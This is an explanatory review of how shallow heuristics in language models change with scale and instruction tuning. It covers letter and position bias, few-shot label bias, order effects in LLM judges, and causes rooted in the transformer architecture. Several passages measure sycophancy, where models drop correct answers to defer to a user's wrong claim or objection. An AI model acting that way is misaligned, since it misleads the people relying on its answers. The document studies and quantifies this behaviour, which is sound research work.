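# How shallow decision heuristics in language models change with scale and instruction tuning

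## What a shallow heuristic is and how a cue changes an answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers use these models to answer questions, grade work and compare alternatives, and often test them with multiple-choice questions. A model's answer can also depend on features irrelevant to the question, such as the order of the options. A shallow heuristic is a rule for picking an answer based on a superficial feature of the prompt (the text the model receives) instead of the content of the question. The feature that triggers the rule is called a cue.

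*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives a simple example from a school science test. Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical. It correctly answered A. Park and Lee then rotated the options so that "heat" moved to B, then C, then D, which put "electrical", "solar" and "light" at A in turn. The model answered A every time. Even so, it gave "heat" probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 in the three new orders, and gave the rest to the option at A.

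A tester can also leave the options alone and change what comes before them. The tester might add a few solved examples whose answers are all B, or a user's comment such as "I think the answer is B". Neither addition gives any information about radiators. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of cue on questions that a model answered correctly without them. The models included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and the question sets included MMLU, a broad exam in school and professional subjects. After wrongly labelled examples, Llama switched to the wrong letter on 388 MMLU questions and kept the right one on 418. After a user's wrong guess, it switched on 258 and kept the right answer on 713.

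### The heuristics and their cues

Position bias is a preference for an item because of where it appears in the prompt. Letter bias is a preference for an answer symbol such as "A", regardless of the answer beside it. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests a plausible origin for each: the token "A" may be more frequent in English than "D", while the last option in a list is the most recent text the model has read. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two biases because each letter always labels the same position. The benchmark's developers moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D, but D was always the last option, so the result could reflect either bias. Separating them requires labels that move independently of position. In longer prompts, such as a list of documents, a preference for the first items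 is called primacy and a preference for the last is called recency.

A few-shot prompt contains a few solved examples before the question the model must answer. Majority-label bias is a preference for the label that occurs most often in those examples. A model may also favour the label of the last example. Examples can also mislead in other ways. In one test from *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), an example gives the wrong label for a question, and the model then receives the same question. In another, which Gupta and colleagues reused, every example question whose answer is the favoured letter ends in the word "squares", so a meaningless pattern points to an answer.

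Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. It covers two easily confused situations. In deference, the prompt includes a claim alongside the question, and the model shifts its answer towards the claim. In capitulation, the model answers, the user objects, and the model abandons its answer. Some heuristics also depend on what the options mean, such as a tendency to choose whichever option declines to answer.

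### How a model arrives at a letter

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step it assigns every possible next token a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum. If z(A) is the logit of "A", then for a question with four options

p(A) = exp z(A) / [exp z(A) + exp z(B) + exp z(C) + exp z(D)].

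In this formula, the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, because the denominator cancels. The relative probability of any two options therefore depends only on their own logits. The difference is measured in log-odds, which many papers call logits.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training sets. "8B" means eight billion parameters. Most current language models have dozens of layers, each containing two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from one place in the text to another, for example from an option to the place where the model must answer. MLP layers transform the information at a single place. The components add their outputs to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. A circuit is a set of components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to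 carry out a behaviour.

Pretraining on text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no training to act as an assistant. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from example prompts paired with desired responses. Preference optimisation then moves it towards responses that people prefer, or that a reward model standing in for them scores highly. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Instruction tuning is post-training that makes a model follow instructions. When researchers compare a base model with its "instruct" version, the term covers the developer's whole post-training process, because many developers release only those two versions.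 Some developers then train the model further to produce a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers.

### Margin, push and flip

This section's account of how a cue changes an answer comes from *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026). Both papers are about sycophancy, but the arithmetic fits any cue that favours a particular option.

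Take the model's own answer to the plain question and the rival option that the cue favours. The margin is the lead of the own answer when no cue is present:

margin = log p(own answer) − log p(rival).

The push is the part of that lead which the cue takes away:

push = margin without the cue − margin with the cue.

A flip is a change of answer to the option the cue favours, and it can happen only if

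push ≥ margin.

De Marez and colleagues call the margin the "truth margin" because they study only questions that the model gets right. Yao and colleagues call it the "gap".

Suppose a small and a large model answer the same two-option question, and the same cue favours the wrong option for both models. The numbers here are invented.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without the cue | 1.5 | 6 |
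| Push | 2 | 4 |
| Margin left under the cue | −0.5 | 2 |
| Probability of own answer without the cue | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| Probability of own answer with the cue | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Outcome | flips | keeps its answer |

The cue shifted the large model's log-odds twice as much as the small model's, but only the small model changed its answer. Changes in probability are misleading too. The probability of the original answer fell by 0.44 in the small model and by 0.12 in the large one, because softmax turns a large change in log-odds into a small change in probability when the model is nearly certain.

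With more than two options, the condition is necessary but not sufficient for the model to switch to the option the cue favours. If the model answers B without the cue and the cue favours C, it may answer A when the cue is added. Yao and colleagues found such cases rare, and treat them as drift on questions where the model holds its answer only weakly.

### What a flip rate mixes together

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the answer changes to the one the cue favours, usually counted among questions the model first answered correctly. It depends on the margin and the push for every question in the test. Suppose five questions have margins of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a cue has a push of 3 on each. Three of the five answers flip, so the rate is 60%. If training doubles the margins and leaves the push at 3, the rate falls to 40%. It also falls to 40% if training halves the push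 and leaves the margins unchanged. A report that "the bias fell" would be true in both cases, but the cue weakened only in the second.

A model that resists a cue only because it is confident in its answers can still be swayed on any question where it is unsure. Its confidence also makes wrong answers just as resistant to the cue as right ones.

Research on option order has the same problem. Ok and colleagues count a question as flipping if the model chooses a different option in at least one of the rotations. If the model keeps the same option through a full rotation, it chooses each letter exactly once, so only flipping questions can make the totals for A, B, C and D uneven. A common bias score, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, therefore equals the flip rate multiplied by the unevenness of the answers to flipping questions. A model that flips on 40% of questions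 with an unevenness of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that flips on 10% with an unevenness of 0.20. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a test of everyday physical reasoning and Llama-3.2-3B on a logic test had nearly equal scores from opposite combinations of the two factors. The accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct option also has the flip rate as a factor.

Their data fit the threshold account well. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95). Within a given model and benchmark, flips were more common when the two leading options were close. A randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller lead than a randomly chosen question that did not about 85% of the time. We would therefore expect order sensitivity to drop from a small model to a large one through better knowledge alone, even if the bias toward the letter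 A stayed the same.

Individual answers can also change while the average barely does. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a test of social bias in which the model may answer or abstain. Scoring one fixed order of the options misstated the overall abstention rate by only 0.21 percentage points, but the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of the questions when the order changed.

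By arithmetic, an answer flips when the push exceeds the margin. Whether the margin predicts which answers will flip is an empirical question that depends on how much the push varies between questions. The evidence is mixed. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested models on prompts that repeat another answer, with or without attributing it to a person. Initial confidence barely predicted the flips. In the same kind of paired draw, it identified the flipping question 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the prompt had no speaker, even answers that began with a probability above 0.99 flipped in 52 to 70% of cases. A probability of 0.99 means a margin of at least 4.6, so pushes larger than that must have been common.

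Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a stronger link between uncertainty and susceptibility to a user's opinion in commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They could not read these models' logits, so they asked each model the same moral question 21 times and used the split in its answers to measure certainty. They also subtracted the rate at which a model changed its answer when the user simply asked again, because some changes happen without pressure. A user's contrary opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the model was clearly divided than on those where all 21 answers agreed. But unanimous questions were so common that they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three most easily swayed models. Unanimity is also imperfect evidence of certainty, because 21 matching answers are compatible with a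 13% chance of the other verdict.

My reading of these results would be too strong if it treated the margin as the whole explanation.

 The margin sets how large a push must be, and the size of the push still has to be measured.

### Comparing models at equal margin

One remedy is to compare models at similar margins. Yao and colleagues take the questions a model answers correctly, sort them by margin into five equal groups, and report the push and the flip rate for each group. Plotting each group at its median margin puts different models on one scale, so differences between them at the same margin don't come from one model being firmer. The models' margins must overlap for this to work, so two models can't be compared if one's least certain fifth is firmer than the other's most certain fifth.

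It also assumes that a logit means the same thing in both models, which may not be true. Suppose post-training only multiplied every logit by four. Margins and pushes would both grow fourfold, but every answer would stay the same, with or without the cue, because the largest logit would still be the largest. Measured in raw logits, however, the cue would seem four times as strong. Comparing the models at equal margin would also mislead. At a margin of 8, the tuned model's push of 12 would flip the answer and the base model's push of 3 would not, even though each individual question has the same outcome in both models.

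The usual correction divides each push by the standard deviation of the model's own margins. In the invented case, the scaled push stays the same, as it should. The choice of unit can change a real result. De Marez and colleagues found that cues moved instruction-tuned models 2.67 logits further than base models, but the difference shrank to about zero after scaling. Raw margins and pushes together determine whether an answer flips, while scaled pushes indicate whether a cue weighs more or less against the model's other preferences.

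### Why base and chat models are hard to compare

A chat model expects its input in a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A base model has usually had little or no training on that format. Testers can give each model the format that suits it, but then the prompts differ. If they use the same format for both, at least one model gets a format that is unfamiliar to it. *LLM DNA* (2025), a method for tracing which models descend from which, did slightly better without templates, by 1 to 3 percentage points, and concludes that plain text is the fairer basis for comparison. But plain text can hide part of a chat model's firmness. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, the typical margin of Mistral's chat model was 5 to 8 logits in plain text and 14 to 16 in its template.

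The format can even change which model seems to know more. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma-3-27B, completing sentences, scored 0.116 higher than the tuned version answering in chat, and it led on every type of fact tested. Because the two versions differed in both weights and format, the gap reflects the combined effect of both.

Multiple-choice tests tend to favour the tuned model instead. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 base and instruct models in two ways. They asked each model to choose an option, then turned every option into a full statement and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with size and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Accuracy on the prompted questions rose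 steeply with size, and it overtook accuracy on the statements at smaller sizes in instruct models than in base models. A correct choice therefore reflects both knowledge and skill at the answer format, and that skill grows with both size and tuning.

A base model may also continue with a new question or a comment where the tester expects a letter. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that scores written answers, acknowledges that this kind of scoring penalises a model for the format of its reply. Reading the logits of the option letters always yields an answer, but it may not be the one the model would have written. Yao and colleagues compared the two and found close agreement for nearly every model. The main exception was Mistral's base model, which wrote no letter on up to a tenth of prompts.

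Finally, a test of flips can use only questions that the model first answers correctly, and base models often answer far fewer correctly. Gupta and colleagues compared base and instruct models mainly by the number of flips, and reported that four of five base models had 0.2 to 4% as many flips as their tuned versions. A fairer comparison, which can be made from their counts, is to divide each model's flips by the number of questions on which it either flipped or kept the correct answer.

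| Model | Base: flipped / kept | Base: share flipped | Instruct: flipped / kept | Instruct: share flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 6,733 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 / 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 11,236 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 / 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 / 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 / 11,906 | 24% |

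When flip rates are compared instead of flip counts, tuned models still flip more than base models, except for Qwen2.5, but the size of the gap changes. Mistral's base model had 1.7% as many flips as the tuned one, but its flip rate was about 13% of the tuned model's. Some of the base models' figures also come from very few usable questions. When the cue was a misleading argument, Llama's base model had 41 usable questions and the tuned version had 1,351, because base models rarely gave a readable answer letter after such a prompt.

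Comparing rates is not enough either, since the questions a weaker model gets right are probably the easier ones. De Marez and colleagues therefore compare two models only on questions that both answer correctly without a cue. They also require each model to produce the right answer at least once in 20 free-form attempts, to filter out lucky guesses between two options. These requirements narrow the test. The comparison of base and instruct models excludes questions that only one model of a pair could answer, and its 28,704 paired observations come from only 87 distinct questions.

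## Preference for an answer option's position or letter

Moving the correct answer between options measures letter bias and position bias together. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on MMLU questions in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. Meta's base model Llama-30B scored 68.2% when every correct answer was at A, 41.2% when every one was at D, and 53.1% when the answers were in their original positions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo scored highest when the correct answers were at C (74.2%) and lowest when they were at D (60.9%).

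### Separating letters from positions

Zheng and colleagues changed the prompt in two ways to find out whether the model preferred certain letters or certain positions. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that the options might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. A preference for a position then no longer favours a particular letter. In a separate test they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, so any remaining preference must come from position.

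The paper measures bias as the standard deviation of recall across the letters, where the recall of A is the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is at A. A model with no preference should have about the same recall for every letter. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the ordinary prompt, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of this model's bias came from the symbols. The standard deviation was 3.8 with numbers in place of letters, 8.1 with letters in brackets, and 6.1 with an instruction to consider the options fairly and without bias.

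Removing the letters affected other models differently. Llama-13B had little bias left, but Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a pronounced bias. In Llama-2-70B, the bias rose slightly on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. This could happen if a model has a letter bias and a position bias that favor different options, because removing the letters would leave the position bias with nothing to offset it.

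Both tests also affect more than the bias. Shuffling the letters makes the prompt unusual, and GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 63.9%. When the letters were removed, Zheng and colleagues scored the open models by the probability of each option's full text, adjusted for length. This is a different task from picking a letter, and models usually did worse at it, so some of the change in bias could come from the new task.

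### Estimating a letter prior and dividing it out

The same paper introduced PriDe, a method that estimates how much a model favours each letter and then corrects for it. PriDe treats the probability of a letter as the product of a prior for the letter and the model's belief in the option beside it:

p(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option at that letter).

Rotating the options changes which belief goes with each letter, while the prior stays where it is. Over a full rotation, every letter appears beside every option once. The beliefs therefore add the same amount to each letter's average log-probability, and only the priors make the averages differ:

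prior(letter) = softmax of the average, over all rotations, of log p(letter).

Suppose the radiator question from the previous section had only two options. The probabilities here are invented.

| Order of the options | p(A) | p(B) | Log-odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. light, B. heat | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.69 |
| A. heat, B. light | 0.818 | 0.182 | 1.50 |
| Average | | | 1.10 |

The model answers A in both orders. Its average log-odds of 1.10 for A correspond to a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Dividing the probabilities in the first order by these priors gives 0.667 / 0.75 = 0.89 for "light" and 0.333 / 0.25 = 1.33 for "heat". Rescaled to sum to one, these become 0.4 and 0.6, and the other order gives the same probabilities. After this correction, the model favours "heat" by 0.41 in log-odds, but its bias of 1.10 towards the letter A is large enough to flip the answer to "light"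 in the first order.

Rotating the options in every question would require as many runs per question as there are options. PriDe rotates them for only a small sample, such as 5% of the test, and averages the resulting priors. Every other question then requires a single run. If the averaged priors are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, and the model assigns 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B on a new question, dividing by the priors changes the answer to B. The method doesn't require the correct answers. Priors from one subject area also reduced the bias in others, although accuracy could fall slightly when the areas were very different.

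PriDe's prior covers position as well as letter, because the letters stay in alphabetical order while the options rotate. The method also assumes that the order of the options does not affect the model's beliefs about them. PriDe's results fit the threshold account in the previous section. It mostly changed answers that the model had given with low confidence, and the new answer was usually the model's original second choice, especially in larger models.

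Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern of bias within model families trained on the same data, such as Llama from 7B to 65B. They suggest that the bias depends on a combination of training data, training order, model size and other settings.

### Base and instruct versions of the same model

In that study, Falcon-40B and its instruct version had almost the same accuracy on MMLU, 51.8% and 51.5%. The base version did best when the correct answers were at C (64.8%) and worst when they were at B (45.2%). The instruct version did best at D (69.1%) and worst at A (38.3%). Tuning changed the preferred option and widened the gap from 19.6 to 30.8 points. A change in knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because overall accuracy barely changed. Vicuna-33B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama-30B, also had a different preferred option from its base model, C instead of A, but its gap was smaller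 than Llama's (21.0 points against 27.0).

These figures come from the probabilities that models assign to the option letters as the first token of a response. *Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier robustness research had looked only at this token, and argues that instruction-tuned models are more robust when scored on the answers they write. The choice of method may matter less for newer models, since Yao and colleagues found that the two methods nearly always agreed.

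The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describes tests of base and instruct versions of a 2B and a 7B model on the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC. The developers asked each question four times, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn, so a model with no preference would choose each position equally often. They measured primacy by comparing the number of A answers with the numbers of B and C answers, and recency by comparing D with B and C. The effect size φ is the square root of χ²/n, where χ² measures how far the counts depart from the expected ones and n is the number of answers. It is zero when the counts match the expected ones.

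| Model | Primacy, Easy | Primacy, Challenge | "Recency", Easy | "Recency", Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 7B base | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 2B instruct | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 7B instruct | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Primacy fell with both size and tuning, and tuning had the larger effect. The 2B instruct model showed much less primacy than the 7B base model. Salamandra's instruct models had only supervised fine-tuning, so the drop did not require preference optimisation.

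Better knowledge probably explains part of the fall, since a model that always answered correctly would choose every position equally often. But it is unlikely to explain all of the effect of tuning. The 7B base model was more accurate than the 2B instruct model on questions where the accompanying text states the answer (0.79 against 0.67), yet it showed over four times as much primacy on ARC. This comparison is only suggestive, because the accuracy figures come from a different test.

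The *Salamandra Technical Report* states that recency effects were larger in smaller models and base models than in their larger and instruction-tuned counterparts. Its figures support the claim about size but contradict the one about tuning. After instruction tuning, the effect rose from 0.10 to 0.26 at 2B on ARC Easy, and it also rose in the other three comparisons.

The label "recency" is also misleading. Because χ² squares each difference, φ is positive whether a model chooses D too often or too rarely. The developers found from the counts that the models chose B more often than D, so the figures partly reflect a preference for an earlier option. The comparison also leaves out every A answer. The 2B base model answered A so often that how it chose among B, C and D had little effect on its answers overall. Tuning removed most of the preference for A, while the choice among the other three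 became more uneven, a change that a single "position bias" score would not show.

### Accuracy spreads in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, compared eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They ran each model on MMLU four times, putting every correct answer at A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The spread is a model's highest accuracy in the four runs minus its lowest. In the English test shown here, the models answered directly, with no examples in the prompt.

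For the other languages, the team used 1,425 translated questions per language and prompted the models to think step by step before answering. Those spreads are therefore not comparable with the English spreads measured without step-by-step prompting. With the same step-by-step prompt, no model had an English spread above 5.1 points.

| Model | Parameters | English, direct | Chinese, step by step | Arabic, step by step | Japanese, step by step | Spanish, step by step |
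|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7B | 15.3 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 6.6 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30B | 8.6 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 7.8 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 12.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685B | 1.6 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6T | 8.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
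| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias, but the direct English results only weakly support this. The 1.7B model has the largest spread, but the 235B model has the second largest, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the spread of its smaller predecessor. Across the seven models with known sizes, the rank correlation between size and spread is −0.36, or about zero without the 1.7B model.

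Part of the irregularity could come from comparing different kinds of model. Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (about 3 billion and 22 billion). But the spread doesn't decline steadily with the number of parameters used per token either, because the 235B model has a larger spread than the 8B one. DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models differ from Qwen's in data and training as well as size. The comparison includes no base models, so it can't show whether a change came from pretraining or post-training.

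The spread also depends on accuracy, so it can shrink as a model improves even if its preference for a letter stays the same. For example, suppose two models guess on some questions and answer the rest correctly. When guessing, both choose A half the time and each of the other three letters one time in six. If the first model guesses on 40% of the questions, it scores 80% when the correct answers are at A and 66.7% when they are elsewhere, a spread of 13.3 points. If the second guesses on 10%, its spread is 3.3 points, a quarter of the first model's.

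An increase in spread with model size is therefore more informative than a decrease. If Qwen3-235B is more accurate than Qwen3-8B, it is uncertain about fewer questions, so its larger spread must come from a stronger preference on those questions.

In other languages, the large Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest average spreads. Some of DeepSeek-V4's spreads are close to chance, which in a test of this size puts a point or two between the highest and lowest of four scores. But GPT-5.2 had a spread of 20.8 points in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B had a spread of 29.5 in Arabic but less than 4 in the other three languages. A model's low spread in English is therefore poor evidence about its spread in another language.

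The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the study measures letter bias and position bias together. Accuracy was usually highest when the correct answer was the first option.

### Where models put the correct answer when they write questions

A model's knowledge can hide its preference for a position when it answers a question, but not when it writes one, because the correct answer can then go in any position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write four-option questions on school subjects and on news articles.

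Tang and colleagues measured unevenness by adding up how far each position's share of the correct answers was from 25%. The score is 0 for an even distribution and 1.5 if every correct answer is in the same position. On the news articles, Qwen3-4B scored 0.65 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.89. On the school subjects, both scored 0.55, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.44 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.45. Mistral-7B was the most even model on both tasks, and some of the most uneven were large commercial models from Google and DeepSeek. They conclude that a larger model does not necessarily have less position bias.

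The paper's news-task score of 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B needs correcting, because the relative standard deviation of the four shares can never be smaller than this score, and the paper reports it as 0.35. By relative standard deviation, the 8B Llama model's shares were slightly more uneven than the 3B model's (0.43 against 0.35).

On the school subjects, Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favoured B, and Gemini models favoured B and C. Nearly all of them underused D. Removing the letters made most models more likely to put the correct answer first. The share of correct answers placed first rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in Qwen3-4B and from 19.9% to 42.3% in Qwen3-30B. Across all ten models, the odds of the correct answer being first rose by 76%. Removing letters had nearly eliminated GPT-3.5-turbo's bias when it answered questions, so the letters have different effects in the two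 tasks.

This evidence suggests that scale does not remove position preferences in general. It is weaker evidence about how models answer questions, because writing a question and choosing an answer may depend on different parts of the model. However, when the prompt asked for a balanced distribution of correct answers, larger models and reasoning models generally complied better than small ones.

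### Order effects when models compare two responses

Developers often use a language model as a judge that reads two responses and picks the better one. Showing the pair again in reverse order reveals whether the judge is choosing a response or a position. The gap in quality between the responses now has the role of the margin. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking, each response i has a strength θᵢ, and

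p(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The log-odds that i beats j are the difference between their strengths, θᵢ − θⱼ. A judge that favours the first position adds a constant to these log-odds, which changes the win probability most when the two strengths are close.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested a smaller and a larger judge from each of three families. The judges compared school texts for ease of understanding and student essays for quality. From the flip rate and the share of flips that favour the first text, we can calculate how far the first text's win rate lies above or below 50%. As with the letter totals for rotated options, only flips can move this rate:

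first text's win rate − 50% = flip rate × (share of flips to the first text − 50%).

| Judge | School texts: flips | To first text | Win rate − 50%, points | Essays: flips | To first text | Win rate − 50%, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 100% | +39 | 66% | 100% | +33 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 99% | +12 | 16% | 86% | +6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 21% | 89% | +8 | 22% | 2% | −11 |
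| Ministral-3-14B | 16% | 89% | +6 | 17% | 2% | −8 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 22% | 61% | +2 | 21% | 21% | −6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 97% | +9 | 27% | 3% | −13 |

The larger Gemma changed its choice far less often when the school texts swapped places, but 99% of these flips still favoured the first text. Fewer pairs were close enough for this preference to decide the choice. In the GPT-5.4 family, the larger judge's flips were more one-sided, which gave it a stronger overall preference on both tasks. Ministral and GPT-5.4 favoured the first text in one task and the second in the other, so a correction estimated on one task could make judgements on the other worse.

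Brocai and Becker found that most flips occur on pairs that human raters placed close together. On the school texts, Gemma-3-12B kept its verdict on 57% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. They argue that flips on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B flipped more than three times as often as GPT-5.4-nano, but its final ranking agreed with the human one almost as well (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69).

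Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far the win rate of the response shown first deviated from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of response pairs with expert human verdicts. They switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated by 0.2 points and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Qwen3-8B had the largest deviation, 19.2 points. In OpenAI's newest pair, the full model deviated more than the mini version, with 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 1.3 for GPT-5.4-mini, while the full and mini versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were nearly equal. A judge with a small deviation can still flip many verdicts when the order is swapped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out.

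Judges usually flipped more often on harder comparisons. Llama-3.3-70B's flip rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding, and the median of 16 judges rose from about 9% to 17%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench. They were also among the most accurate judges on that test, which suggests that they did not find the pairs hard to judge.

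The type of material can matter more than the choice of judge. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the responses was swapped, but in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) it gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest deviation of 4.1 points on MT-Bench. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that when the same model judged summaries, it chose the second response in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no position preference on those summaries.

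A model's size can also matter less than its generation. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the newer Qwen3-4B gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of 1,120 pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, compared with 76.2% for the older and larger Llama3-8B.

A strong order preference can also make a judge seem less able to tell good responses from bad than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs. A statistical model without a term for position ranked this judge 17th of 18 for sensitivity to quality. *OSCAR* adds a separate position term for each judge, much as PriDe separates a letter's prior from the model's belief in an option.

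## Preference for the start or end of a long prompt

When a prompt contains many items, such as twenty documents or a hundred candidate answers, a model can favour those at the start (primacy), those at the end (recency), or both. Part of this preference comes from the transformer, the design used in most current language models, and exists before training begins.

### Why an untrained transformer favours both ends

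In a transformer, only attention heads carry information between tokens, and the causal mask lets each token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. Information from the first token can therefore reach every other token, but information from the last token can't reach any other.

This asymmetry builds up over the layers. In a model with random weights, attention is roughly uniform, so each token takes a roughly equal average of itself and the tokens before it. In a four-token prompt, the fourth token therefore holds a quarter of each token after one layer. The second layer averages these mixtures again. The first token makes up all of the first mixture, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the fourth token's new average is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 0.52. The fourth token appears only in the last mixture, so its own share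 is 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.06.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, treated the mask as a graph of routes between tokens. They proved that in a model with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Real models don't end up this way. One reason, which the proof leaves out, is that a layer adds to a token's running total instead of replacing it. This "residual connection" gives the last token a direct route to the output. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, includes it by treating each layer as a blend:

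new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × average of the available tokens.

With α = 0.5, the four-token example gives these shares of the last token's final state:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone, 2 layers | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Attention alone, 3 layers | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| With residual connections, 2 layers | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
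| With residual connections, 3 layers | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With residual connections, tokens at the start and end of a prompt have more influence than those in the middle. Chowdhury found the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, by measuring how much a small change to each input token altered the last token's final state. The most influential positions had about 100 times the effect of the least influential ones before pretraining and about 1,000 times after. Chowdhury does not claim that this sensitivity predicts how accurately a model retrieves facts.

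### How position encodings pull towards nearby tokens

Most models also have a position encoding, which gives attention heads information about where tokens stand. One type, ALiBi, lowers a token's attention score by a fixed amount m for each step of distance. Within a single layer this favours recent tokens. Over many layers the number of indirect routes from distant tokens grows, which works in the opposite direction. Wu and colleagues show that after t layers, the influence of a token x places back is roughly proportional to

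(number of ways to choose x items from t + x) × exp(−mx),

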